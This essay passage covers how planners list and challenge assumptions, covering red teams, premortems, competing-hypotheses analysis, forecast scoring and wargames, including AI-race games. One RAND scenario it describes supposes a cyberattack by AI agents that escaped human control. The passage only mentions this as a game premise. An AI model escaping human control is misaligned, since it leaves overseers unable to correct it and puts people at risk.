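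Anthropic's competitors got involved in the dispute. Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement included similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he urged the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer. Whatever Altman intended, the agreement weakened Anthropic's position by giving the Pentagon a replacement. Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and so did a group of OpenAI and Google employees, which showed that a company and some of its employees could take different sides.

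Anthropic's resolve also varied with what was at stake. On 24 February it dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and three days later it accepted a federal ban rather than give up two restrictions on how customers use Claude. A competitor that concluded from the first decision that Anthropic gives way under pressure would have wrongly predicted the second.

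## How to list a plan's assumptions and challenge them

A plan's timetable often contains unnoticed forecasts about rivals and third parties. For instance, a plan to start escorting ships in the second week of a war assumes that an ally will have lent a base by then, even if it never mentions the ally. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Planners therefore need to write down their assumptions before they argue about probabilities.

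### Finding the assumptions

One method is the key assumptions check, which American intelligence analysts learn from the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*. The summary *Key Assumptions Check* gives the steps. Analysts write their current judgment where everyone can see it, list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgment to hold, and then challenge each one. The check is most useful at the start of a project, but it also helps when a group has worked on a problem so long that its members no longer notice what they take for granted.

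The hunt for the Washington sniper in October 2002 shows why it helps to list a plan's assumptions and challenge them. Many investigators and commentators expected a lone white man, and witnesses had reported a white van. The killers were two Black men in a blue Chevrolet, whose licence plate police had checked several times during the attacks. The assumption that the killer was driving a van affected which cars officers searched, even though nobody had decided that it must be true.

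American military planners define an assumption more narrowly. Joint doctrine defines it as something planners presume to be true in the absence of facts, as Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War* explains. It has to be logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue. Marshall (2011), in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution*, contrasts it with a fact, such as the verified position of an enemy unit.

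NATO's planning doctrine, *AJP-5*, sets almost the same three tests and also forbids planners from using an assumption to remove a critical problem, such as an adversary's capabilities, or to credit their own side with unrealistic successes. The belief that the American military could quickly reopen the Strait of Hormuz would have been hard to defend under that rule. If an assumption becomes false, NATO planners have to prepare a branch, which is a contingency option built into the plan.

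The weak point of these tests is the word "realistic", because people nearly always think their own assumptions are realistic. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) describe a method they developed for the US Army that avoids this problem by having planners ask what could break an assumption. They call an assumption important, or in Dewar's later term "load-bearing", if its failure would force the organisation to change its plans significantly. The planners then choose a date and look for plausible events before it that would violate each important assumption. Dewar and colleagues stress that an assumption may fail in more than one way. For example, a country's enforcement of export controls might fail because its government changed, China retaliated, or smugglers outwitted its customs officers.

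For each important assumption, the planner should record a claim that could prove false, a date, a probability and how the plan would change if the claim fails. For example, "The rival lacks the will to fight" is too vague to check, so the planner could replace it with "The rival will leave the island within 30 days of a blockade." Two officials who agreed on the vague version may then find that they disagree on the precise one, with one giving it a 90% probability and the other 50%.

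### Three assumptions in an AI race

Suppose a government plans to speed up its AI development for two years because it thinks that it can stay ahead and that its rival would exploit any pause. An official finds three important assumptions in the plan.

| Assumption | Chance that it holds until the end of 2028 | What the plan becomes if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The rival would not slow down even if the government paused its own largest training runs for six months | 80% | Unnecessary, because both sides could have gone more slowly |
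| The rival will not sabotage the government's large data centres | 80% | Slower and more expensive, because the government has to guard its data centres and spread them out |
| The countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines will keep their present controls on sales to the rival | 80% | A race against a rival with much more computing power |

Each of the three assumptions has an 80% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the plan is about as likely to fail as to succeed. An official who reviewed only one of the assumptions would find nothing alarming.

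That figure changes if one event could make several assumptions fail. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious accident at one of the government's own AI laboratories. The rival might then decide that the technology is too dangerous to race for, and try to disrupt the government's most dangerous project. Suppliers might no longer trust the government enough to follow its controls. If each assumption holds 40% of the time after an accident and 90% otherwise, each still has an 80% chance of holding overall. All three hold together 0.2 × 0.4³ + 0.8 × 0.9³ = 60% of the time, so the plan is more likely to work as written. But the chance that all three fail rises from 0.8% to 4.4%.

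If each of the three assumptions has an 80% chance of holding, the plan's chance of holding could be anywhere from 40%, if no two ever fail together, to 80%, if all three always do. The planner therefore has to ask what could break several assumptions at once. Some events also make one assumption more likely to hold and another less likely. A rival that fears it is losing is less likely to slow down and more likely to use sabotage, so evidence for the assumption that it won't slow down should make the planner more worried about the assumption that it won't use sabotage.

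The 80% estimate for suppliers combines four forecasts, since the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all have to keep their controls. If they decide independently, each has to be about 95% likely to do so for that estimate to hold.

### Choosing which assumptions to attack

A team rarely has time to examine every assumption thoroughly. It can rank them by working out how far the probability of each one would have to fall before the decision changed, then asking whether the estimate could be wrong by that much.

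Using the payoffs from earlier, suppose that racing gains 10 if there is no sabotage and the controls hold, and loses 30 otherwise. Holding back loses 10 if the rival presses on and nothing if the rival slows down too. If the three assumptions are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, the expected value of racing is 10 × 0.64 − 30 × 0.36 = −4.4 and that of holding back is −10 × 0.8 = −8, so racing has the smaller expected loss.

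If the other estimates stay the same, holding back becomes the better choice when the chance of no sabotage falls below about 69%. The same threshold applies to the assumption about suppliers. The chance that the rival would not slow down has to fall much further, below 44%. Based on these margins, the team should challenge the assumptions about sabotage and suppliers first.

But the quality of the evidence matters too. Analysts can study several years of suppliers following or evading American controls, but nobody has tried a six-month pause to see what China would do. If sensible analysts put the chance that the rival would not slow down anywhere between 40% and 95%, that assumption belongs near the top of the list despite its wide margin. Nobody can score it unless the government pauses, so the team could add a related claim that it can check, for example that no leading developer in the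 rival country will delay a model over safety concerns before July 2027.

### Devil's advocates, red teams and premortems

*A Tradecraft Primer* describes devil's advocacy as challenging a single, strongly held view by building the best possible case for an alternative. In the race plan, the advocate would argue that the rival will sabotage the data centres, and would have to explain when, how and why. This helps most when a team agrees too easily, but it tests only the view the advocate has chosen.

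Experiments give devil's advocacy modest support. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of business students work on a company's strategy. Groups that used devil's advocacy made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but their members were less satisfied and less willing to work together again. In 2001 Nemeth and colleagues reported that groups with a member who really disagreed produced more and better solutions than groups with a member who only played devil's advocate.

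It is better to have an assumption challenged by someone who already doubts it. In 1950, for example, the US officials Edmund Clubb and Alexis Johnson took seriously China's warning that it would enter the Korean War. An official who expected China to stay out might have argued just as fluently that it would enter, but his colleagues would have known that he didn't believe it.

A red team that argues as the rival is meant instead to correct mirror-imaging. Its members start from what the rival's leaders want, fear and believe, and choose the rival's response to the plan. Simply imagining oneself in the rival's position helps less than one might expect. In 2011 Green and Armstrong gave students disguised descriptions of nine real conflicts and asked them to predict each decision by thinking about how every party saw the situation. Second-year university students were right 33% of the time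 and more experienced naval postgraduates 31%, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of students took the roles and dealt with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

One analyst who spends an afternoon trying to think like Beijing is unlikely to discover much. A red team needs people who know the rival's language, institutions and past decisions, and opponents whose moves it has to answer. It must also be allowed to choose actions that the planners consider irrational. If its members share the planners' sources and training, they may just reproduce the planners' own view.

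In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its plan has already failed. The leader of the race project might say that it is now January 2029 and the rival is ahead. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading them out. Doubters can speak without seeming disloyal, because the leader has asked everybody to explain a failure. A premortem is a good way to find assumptions missing from the list because, unlike devil's advocacy, it does not need anyone to know beforehand which assumption is weak.

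Researchers have mostly tested how a premortem changes people's opinions rather than whether it makes those opinions more accurate. In a 2010 experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Lower confidence is an improvement if the plan is bad, but a premortem will probably also reduce a team's confidence in a sound plan.

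### What happened when analysts used competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses is the best-tested technique. Analysts list the possible explanations across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, and try to disprove explanations rather than confirm a favourite. *A Tradecraft Primer* applies it to the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground, with columns for a cult, a terrorist group, a political movement and a criminal group.

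In the AI race, the columns might list three possible Chinese strategies, which are a sprint to superintelligence, a long race for general AI, and a drive to use AI in industry. Xi's calls for caution fit all three, so they do not help to choose between them. China's low orders for Nvidia chips are more useful because they count against a sprint.

To score the matrix, analysts usually rate each item from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative scores. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives the example of one explanation with ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 and another with 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Under this rule, the second ranks higher because its negative total is −1 rather than −2, even though almost no evidence supports it. The rule also leaves out how likely each explanation was before the analyst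 saw the evidence.

American law has required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques like these since 2004, but hardly anyone had tested whether they improved judgment. Mandel and colleagues randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into two groups. One group had half a day of training in the analysis of competing hypotheses and then used it, while the other chose its own methods. Most were new to the job, and the average experience was 14 months.

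The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common 12 features, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. Given the man's features, and assuming that features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives correct probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) later examined the same analysts' written work to see how they had reached their answers.

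| Result | Used competing hypotheses | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 percentage points | 21 percentage points |
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between how useful analysts thought each clue was and how useful it really was | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Took the tribes' shares of the population into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
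| Picked the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Reached a conclusion consistent with their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The experiment gives no sign that the technique makes analysts more accurate. It doesn't prove that the technique makes them less accurate either, because the difference in average error was not statistically significant. Random answers would have had an average error of 33 points, so both groups did only slightly better than chance. An analyst who ignored all 12 features and gave the tribes' shares of the population as answers would have been off by only 9.5 points. The technique gives analysts no reason to look at those shares, and most who used it didn't look at them.

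Analysts also failed to follow the technique they had just learned. Only 5 of the 25 counted just the inconsistent evidence, as the rule requires, and 10 did not check whether reading a few key items differently would change the conclusion.

The puzzle was much tidier than real intelligence, with exact figures and a complete list of explanations, but Mandel and colleagues see no reason why the technique should work better on messier problems. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) later tested it with evidence of varying reliability and again found no advantage. The matrix did help analysts see which clues were useful, so a planner could draw one for that purpose, then calculate the probabilities with Bayes' rule instead of the count of inconsistencies.

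People tend to give the parts of an event a higher total probability than the event as a whole, as the totals of 154% and 177% illustrate. A team listing the ways a plan can fail may therefore reach a much higher total if it estimates the chances of sabotage by hackers, by insiders and by missile separately than if it estimates the chance of sabotage once. The team should make both estimates and explain the difference.

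Mandel and colleagues found that adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% improved accuracy more than the technique did, reducing the average error from 23 points to 15. A team can do this by dividing each probability by the total. For example, if it gives a rival a 60% chance of yielding, 40% of holding out and 20% of attacking first, the total is 120%, so the adjusted chance of yielding is 50%.

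Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts then cut the error to 9 points, and groups of three got most of this benefit. Some of the improvement was purely mathematical, since averaging random answers also reduced their error by moving them towards 25% for every tribe. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, while averaging random answers did not. Planners with little time may get more from asking three people for independent estimates than from sending one person on a course.

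### How to score a forecast

To find out whose estimates to trust, a planner has to record them and compare them with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better.

Suppose Anna puts the chance that a rival will yield at 0.8 and Ben puts it at 0.6. If the rival yields, Anna scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If it resists, Anna scores 0.8² = 0.64 and Ben scores 0.6² = 0.36. Lower scores are better, so Anna beats Ben by 0.12 if the rival yields but trails him by 0.28 if it resists. Somebody who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the rival does.

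If rivals in such cases really yield 80% of the time, Anna will average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 and Ben will average 0.20. Anna cannot improve her expected score by exaggerating. A forecast of 0.9, for example, would average a worse 0.17. The score therefore rewards people for reporting what they believe, unlike a system that counts only whether the more likely outcome occurred.

It takes many forecasts to tell good judgment from luck. In the running example, a challenger should go ahead at an estimate of 0.8 but not at 0.7. If the true probability is 0.8, the two forecasts' Brier scores average 0.16 and 0.17, and it would take about 250 independent cases for that gap to reach twice its standard error. No government faces 250 similar crises, but governments can score their analysts on hundreds of smaller questions, such as whether a parliament will pass a sanctions bill by June, and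 give more weight to those who do well.

### What forecasting tournaments have shown

The largest experiment on this began in 2011, when IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, started a four-year tournament in which research teams forecast about 500 political, economic and military events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won by a wide margin. It recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams.

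Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that about an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average different estimates. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. The project also put the top 2% of forecasters into separate teams, and they stayed well ahead in later years, which would be unlikely if their earlier success had been luck.

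The project's best forecasts combined many people's estimates, gave more weight to those with good records, and then moved the average away from 50%. That last step makes sense when people have different evidence. If five analysts each estimate a 70% chance that a rival will yield, each for a separate reason, their combined evidence justifies a forecast above 70%. One common formula squares the odds, which turns 70% into 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 84%.

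In the running example, that adjustment moves the estimate from below the break-even probability of 0.75 to above it. Adjusting would be a dangerous mistake if all five analysts had read the same intercepted message. Mandel and colleagues cite research that found intelligence analysts' forecasts too cautious, so some adjustment may be justified. But an organisation should use its own forecasting record to work out how much to adjust before it applies the formula to a decision about war.

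It is less certain whether such methods beat ordinary intelligence analysis. Mandel and colleagues cite a study by Stastny and Lehner, which found that a classified prediction market where American analysts bet on events was substantially more accurate than conventional reports. Mandel (2019) later argued that readers should be "somewhat skeptical" of that result because the reports had often expressed likelihood in words, and other people had to guess the intended probabilities.

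Tournament questions also differ from the ones in a race plan because they had clear answers, usually within a year, and many concerned events with a long history of similar cases. A forecaster who is good at predicting elections may have no special insight into whether China would match an American pause. The tournaments are strong evidence that training, teams and averaging improve forecasts, but they provide no tested estimate of a rival's resolve in an unprecedented situation.

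### Team B and the reports nobody answered

The best-known attempt to challenge an official estimate made the estimate worse. In the mid-1970s, critics accused the CIA, with some justification, of underestimating the growth of Soviet missile forces. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders examine the same intelligence as the agency's own analysts. The panel on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. Two other panels, on the narrower questions of air defences and missile accuracy, caused less controversy.

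Team B accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, of assuming that Soviet leaders wanted stability because American leaders did. The question was fair to raise, but the panel replaced one untested assumption with another, that Moscow was seeking superiority and would spend whatever it took. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. When the panel found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one, a claim that no evidence could have counted against.

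The organisers deliberately chose members who were more pessimistic about the Soviet threat than the CIA was. The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 1978 that this had decided the outcome in advance. Nobody set up a panel to argue that the CIA was too pessimistic, although the agency later found that its estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union was modernising its nuclear forces. Members also leaked the findings to the press, and opponents of arms control used them to argue their case.

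A safer design would have had one panel argue that the estimate was too low and another that it was too high. Both panels would have had to say in advance what evidence would change their minds and make forecasts that somebody could score later. In an AI race, a red team is likely to repeat Team B's mistake if all its members already believe that China will never slow down, or if they all want a pause.

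Other red teams were right but had no effect. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team to try to smuggle weapons and fake bombs past airport security. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, told the 9/11 Commission that his teams had succeeded up to 90% of the time. He said managers told them not to write up some findings or retest airports where they had found serious weaknesses. A later government investigation agreed that the FAA had badly mismanaged the programme.

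Caine's warnings about the Strait of Hormuz reached the president, so access to the top is not enough either, and someone must be obliged to respond. A government could name an official who must reply in writing to each of the red team's main findings before the plan goes ahead, and either change the plan or explain why the finding is wrong. If the official rejects a finding, the reply should include a probability and a time frame, such as "We put the chance of a closure within two weeks at 15%." The red team can compare that figure with its own, and the official should also have to say what the military would do if the strait closed. A reply that only called a closure "unlikely" would let the official claim afterwards to have known about the risk.

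## How to test assumptions in wargames with human players

Wargames use the kind of role-playing that helped Green and Armstrong's students predict decisions, but on a larger scale. Umpires work out the results of each move and the players must respond, so planners can see what happens to their plan when someone tries to defeat it.

A game tests an assumption only if the assumption can fail during play. If the rules of a blockade game make the rival leave the island after 30 days, the players may learn a lot about ships and supplies but will learn nothing about the rival's resolve.

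### How to design the game

Designers first have to decide what the game is for. CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) separates games that prepare leaders for decisions, games that study how people decide, and games that analyse a particular military problem. It warns that using a game for a purpose it was not built for leads to faulty conclusions. For example, a training game may need a crisis in every session to give officers practice, so counting its crises would not help forecast real ones.

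The rival's players should be free to give way, hold out, strike first or do something the planners have not considered. Third parties need their own players too, because if the umpires act for every country outside the main contest, they also decide who stays neutral. A player in the role of Japan or Saudi Arabia can allow supply flights, refuse combat missions and ask for something in return.

Like the members of a red team, players need to understand the side they represent. In CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), the transcript of an event about its blockade games, RAND researcher Jacob Heim describes playing on the Chinese side. He was trained as a mathematician, and the person representing Taiwan was a physicist. When Heim's team tried to negotiate an end to the blockade, it soon asked for people from the State Department.

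Players who do not know the rival well can assume that it thinks as they do, an error called mirror-imaging. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan crisis game in which Americans played China. The China team backed down when a human American team signalled that it was willing to act, but attacked two Taiwanese island groups when an AI-run American team signalled that it wanted to avoid a confrontation. The game is better evidence of how Americans expect Beijing to react than of whether firmness deters Beijing, as the institute's warning about mirror-imaging suggests.

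To test whether an assumption matters, designers should change only that assumption between runs. In a study that CSIS cites, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg told some groups that an enemy had shot down a drone and others that it had shot down a manned aircraft. Players retaliated less for the drone, and records of their discussions helped explain why.

Even a large difference between two sets of games can be due to chance. Suppose a planner wants to know whether a third party's public promise of help makes the rival more resolved, and runs 12 games, six with the promise and six without. The rival yields in five of the six games without the promise and in only two of the six with it. If the promise made no difference, and the rival would have yielded in seven of the 12 games anyway, chance would put at least five of those seven in the group without the promise about 12% of the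 time.

Umpires have the most influence where the evidence is weakest. In the CSIS invasion games, they worked from a 125-page rulebook, settled combat with dice and tables, and used their own judgment only for situations nobody had foreseen (Cancian, Cancian and colleagues, *Conflict in the Western Pacific and the Defense Industrial Base*). Test data helped with the tables. The designers estimated that one defensive missile has a 70% chance of stopping an incoming missile, so two have a 1 − 0.3² = 91% chance. Nobody has comparable data on how many losses a government will accept before it gives in, so designers should let the players decide when to give in. If the umpires have to decide, they should write down the odds before play and roll dice.

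In a wargame at William & Mary, the umpires steered the Chinese side's escalation. A local Chinese commander used force and destroyed an American ship, which gave the American team a crisis to handle. The incident reflects the umpires' decisions, so it isn't evidence of how China escalates.

Designers should also record why players made each move, because analysts can check those reasons against other evidence. Before a move, players can privately write down how likely they think the other side is to yield and what would change their minds. Heim explained that a strong invasion option gave his team more ways to escalate the blockade, because it could invade if the blockade failed. The team's moves alone would not have revealed this reasoning, which an intelligence analyst could follow up by looking for evidence of how confident Chinese commanders are about an invasion.

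### Sigma II and Millennium Challenge

In September 1964 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff held Sigma II, a game about whether bombing would make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The senior players included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force. Americans also played the government in Hanoi. As the team playing the United States increased the bombing, Hanoi's team kept fighting and sent more troops south. The United States team turned to large ground forces.

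The real bombing campaign began less than six months later, and the first Marine combat units landed within a week of it. Hanoi held out, much as the Americans playing it had. One correct result doesn't prove that the method is reliable, because those players had no special access to Hanoi's thinking. But the game gave the administration a reason for doubt, that North Vietnam had little industry to lose, and the administration could check this without playing again. LeMay could still argue that gradual bombing was a poor test of the much heavier campaign he wanted.

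Millennium Challenge 2002 was far larger, involving about 13,500 participants and costing $250 million. The US Joint Forces Command used it to test new ways of fighting against an unnamed state in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded that state's forces. The American side sent him an ultimatum that amounted to a demand for surrender. Van Riper judged that his political leaders could not accept it and that the Americans would attack anyway, so he struck first with missiles and small boats. The simulated attack sank 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier.

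The controllers refloated the fleet. They then ordered Van Riper's forces to switch on air-defence radars so that the Americans could destroy them, and stopped him from shooting at aircraft bringing in troops. He gave up his command in protest.

The controllers had a practical reason to refloat the ships, because thousands of real troops were waiting to train on fixed dates. But once they restricted Van Riper's later moves, the American victory was no longer evidence that the new methods worked. Joint Forces Command's report conceded that the ending had become scripted. The controllers could have restarted the exercise and still reported the first attack as a finding about how a cornered state might respond to an ultimatum.

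### The CSIS games on Taiwan

Cancian and Heginbotham ran a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times for CSIS. Each side had two or three players, mostly people with senior experience in government, the armed forces or think tanks. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but suffered heavy losses. One run ended very differently because the player for China tried to defend the Chinese coast while invading, and lost the invasion fleet in a single turn. Someone who saw only that run would have thought an invasion hopeless from the start.

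Third parties strongly affected the outcomes of the games. The Hill's *Think tank simulation predicts ‘heavy’ losses on all sides* reports that China quickly took Taiwan when the island fought alone. CSIS's *Report Launch―The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) lists access to bases in Japan among the main lessons of the 24 runs. CSIS concluded that American fighter and attack aircraft could not take part effectively without those bases.

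The designers also varied when and where Japanese forces could fight. In one run that favoured China, they could not attack outside Japan's own waters and airspace, even after China had attacked Japan. In another run that favoured Taiwan, they could fight from the first turn.

China's players struck bases in Japan in all 18 runs that used pessimistic assumptions. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that attacks on American forces there could quickly draw Japan into the war. A Chinese planner must therefore choose between letting American aircraft operate from Japan and risking a war with Japan as well. How likely Japan is to do no more than lend bases depends partly on whether China strikes them.

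The games cannot be used to estimate how likely Japan is to open its bases or the United States is to fight, because the designers decided both before play began. CSIS also told the players to follow their best strategy rather than predict what the real governments would do. In fourteen of the pessimistic runs, CSIS changed at least four assumptions at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. Changing several together was still a sensible way to look for conditions in which China might win, though none of the 18 runs ended in a clear Chinese success.

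Cancian and Heginbotham's *Lights Out?* studied a blockade of Taiwan through 26 games. In most of them, the designers fixed how far each side would escalate. In the other five, the players could escalate, back down or negotiate, which makes those games the most useful for studying resolve. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that players often took small steps as signals and that their opponents answered with steps of their own. Naval forces exchanged fire in all five games. None of the American teams wanted to risk escalation, yet CSIS counted only three that avoided it, which must mean that those three kept the fighting limited.

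Taiwanese players refused to make concessions when they represented Taiwan. In some of the games Taiwan had to make large political concessions, so the choice of players may have affected the result. Taiwanese players presumably understood their own society better than Americans did. But they had a reason to appear firm in front of researchers who would publish the results, because Taiwan wants Beijing to believe it will hold out.

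Eric Heginbotham, one of the designers, wondered whether the United States might be more reluctant to fight over a blockade than over an invasion, but said five games were too few for a definite conclusion. The games offer even less evidence about Europe, because players did not decide what European countries would do. CSIS assumed that most would stay out and that Britain and France would send only small squadrons.

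### Games about an AI race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes almost four years of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to build transformative AI. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and what research to fund, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep these moves secret, and a facilitator then works out the results.

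Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Companies told governments that safety mattered to them but often gave it a low priority internally. Even when teams agreed to slow down and work on safety, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Teams usually cooperated only when a government forced them to, for instance by nationalising a company. They often split into an American bloc and a Chinese one, and the losing bloc sometimes used force to stop the other from deploying its most advanced AI.

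The facilitators also came to think that an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical to a good outcome. This fits Cebul and colleagues' argument that a rival needs assurance as well as threats.

The rules make some of these results more likely. Secret moves make cheating easy, and a game lasts less than five hours on average, so a player who breaks an agreement does not have to deal with the same partner for years afterward. The facilitators designed the game, judged the moves and reported what they had learned, and they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these sources of bias. They also found that even Americans had trouble switching between playing a Democratic and a Republican president, which suggests how hard it must be for a foreigner to play China's leaders.

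The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has run a similar game. In one version, China's leaders were competent, deeply worried about losing control of AI, and unwilling to accept American dominance. In another, the American government was worried about losing control and led an international agreement to pause. These versions can help planners imagine what a frightened government might do, but they are not evidence that Beijing or Washington is frightened, because the designers wrote the fear into the roles. One player thought afterwards that China could have been bolder and pushed for a deal earlier. Planners could examine that idea whether or not China's real leaders have the same fear.

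RAND's Day After exercises put American officials in a crisis involving advanced AI. Players spend two hours advising the president, and nobody plays China. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which intelligence agencies learn that China has begun a crash programme to build AGI. Players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

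The evidence does not establish that Beijing is running a crash programme, so the exercise shows how Americans might respond to a report of one, but not whether they should believe it.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran another scenario in which players faced a huge cyberattack and did not know at first who was responsible. The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or AI agents that had escaped human control, and some of these responses were incompatible. A government that guessed wrong could attack a rival that was not responsible.

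| Game | Number of runs | Players | What the designers decided in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43, from 2020 to 2024 | Usually 8 to 12 people, with at least some AI specialists in 39 games | AI becomes radically more powerful, and teams can act in secret |
| AI Futures | About 25 before April 2025 | People in roles such as the American president or China's leadership | AI progresses very fast, and some versions fix what leaders fear |
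| Two Moonshots | 6 | Groups advising the American president | China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 10 to 16 people, all playing American officials | AI agents outside human control are behind the cyberattack |

RAND developed another game, Breakwater, to study when one side in the AI race would attack the other's AI projects. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026) presents the results of early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. Part of the research examines how players' beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take.

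Those beliefs could determine whether an attack seems worthwhile. In the earlier example, a preventive attack became the better choice once the chance that the rival would gain and use a decisive advantage passed 0.1. A designer could tell half the teams that the rival is one year from such an advantage and the other half that it is ten years away, and keep everything else the same. If only the first group attacked, governments would have a reason to be careful with public claims about how close they are to a breakthrough.

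### How much weight a result can bear

Suppose the challenger in the running example tests its plan in five games, and the rival yields in four. That suggests a probability of 0.8, above the break-even point of 0.75. But if the rival had only a 50% chance of yielding in each game, there would still be a 19% chance of it yielding in at least four of the five.

More games would reduce this kind of error but not the errors that all the games share. If every player representing China is an American who thinks Beijing backs down under pressure, 1,000 games will give a very precise estimate of what such Americans believe but won't show whether they are right.

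Players may also act more readily than real leaders. They have given up a day to play, nobody dies if they make a mistake, and a team that does nothing may feel it is wasting its turn. This bias doesn't always lead to escalation, though. When Thomas Schelling ran games about the Berlin crisis for American officials in 1961, the organisers had trouble getting a fight started. The American teams in CSIS's blockade games were also reluctant to escalate. Planners therefore can't correct for the bias by lowering every estimate of escalation by a fixed amount. Replacing people with computers brings other biases. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) notes that early attempts by the American military to do so led to more nuclear use.

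In a series of wargames about nuclear escalation, Chinese teams recommended using nuclear weapons in seven of the twelve games in which they faced defeat on Taiwan. But CSIS warned readers not to infer the probability of nuclear use from the results.

Repeated games are much better at uncovering moves that planners have missed. If each group of players has a 10% chance of thinking of a particular move, the chance that at least one group thinks of it is 41% in five games and 92% in 24. A planner needs to see the move only once to start asking whether the rival could make it and what would happen next. If the move doesn't appear in five games, that is only weak evidence that the rival won't think of it.

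### Getting a result to the people who decide

Senior officials can play a wargame or hear its exact findings and still not act on them. The president's national security adviser took part in Sigma II, but the administration went ahead with the bombing. Officials also did not act on the findings of the Hormuz games before the 2026 war with Iran.

Planners will find it harder to dismiss a game's result if they have linked the game to a specific assumption beforehand. They might write that a host country has an 80% chance of opening its bases within 48 hours, and describe how the plan would change if it refused. If the host's player then refuses in several games, the official in charge has to change the plan or answer the player's reasons in writing, as with a red team's findings. The game also has to take place while the plan can still change. Once troops are waiting on fixed dates, as they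 were in Millennium Challenge, the organisers have a strong reason to protect the schedule.

Another way to test assumptions is to let future decision-makers play. Scott Swift, a retired admiral on the CSIS panel, pointed out that the US Naval War College ran about 300 games between 1919 and 1941. Many of the players later commanded ships and fleets in the Pacific. Admiral Chester Nimitz said after the war that the games had prepared the navy for nearly everything except Japan's suicide attacks. He may have remembered the successful predictions better than the failures, but the officers had at least practised fighting Japan before the war.

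Members of the House committee on China played a Taiwan wargame in April 2023, and the committee adopted ten recommendations the following month. Its leaders already wanted to arm Taiwan faster, so the game may have made the issue feel more urgent without changing anyone's mind.

Publishing a game can also help, because officials can then discuss it openly and cite it in budget hearings. By Cancian and colleagues' count, readers downloaded the invasion report 38,000 times and news outlets cited it more than 1,000 times. But as a result spreads, people tend to leave out its conditions. A headline might read "Taiwan survives a Chinese invasion," but a minister needs to know that Taiwan survived in most of the games in which the United States fought and could use bases in Japan.

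## Using language models to play the rival or forecast its moves

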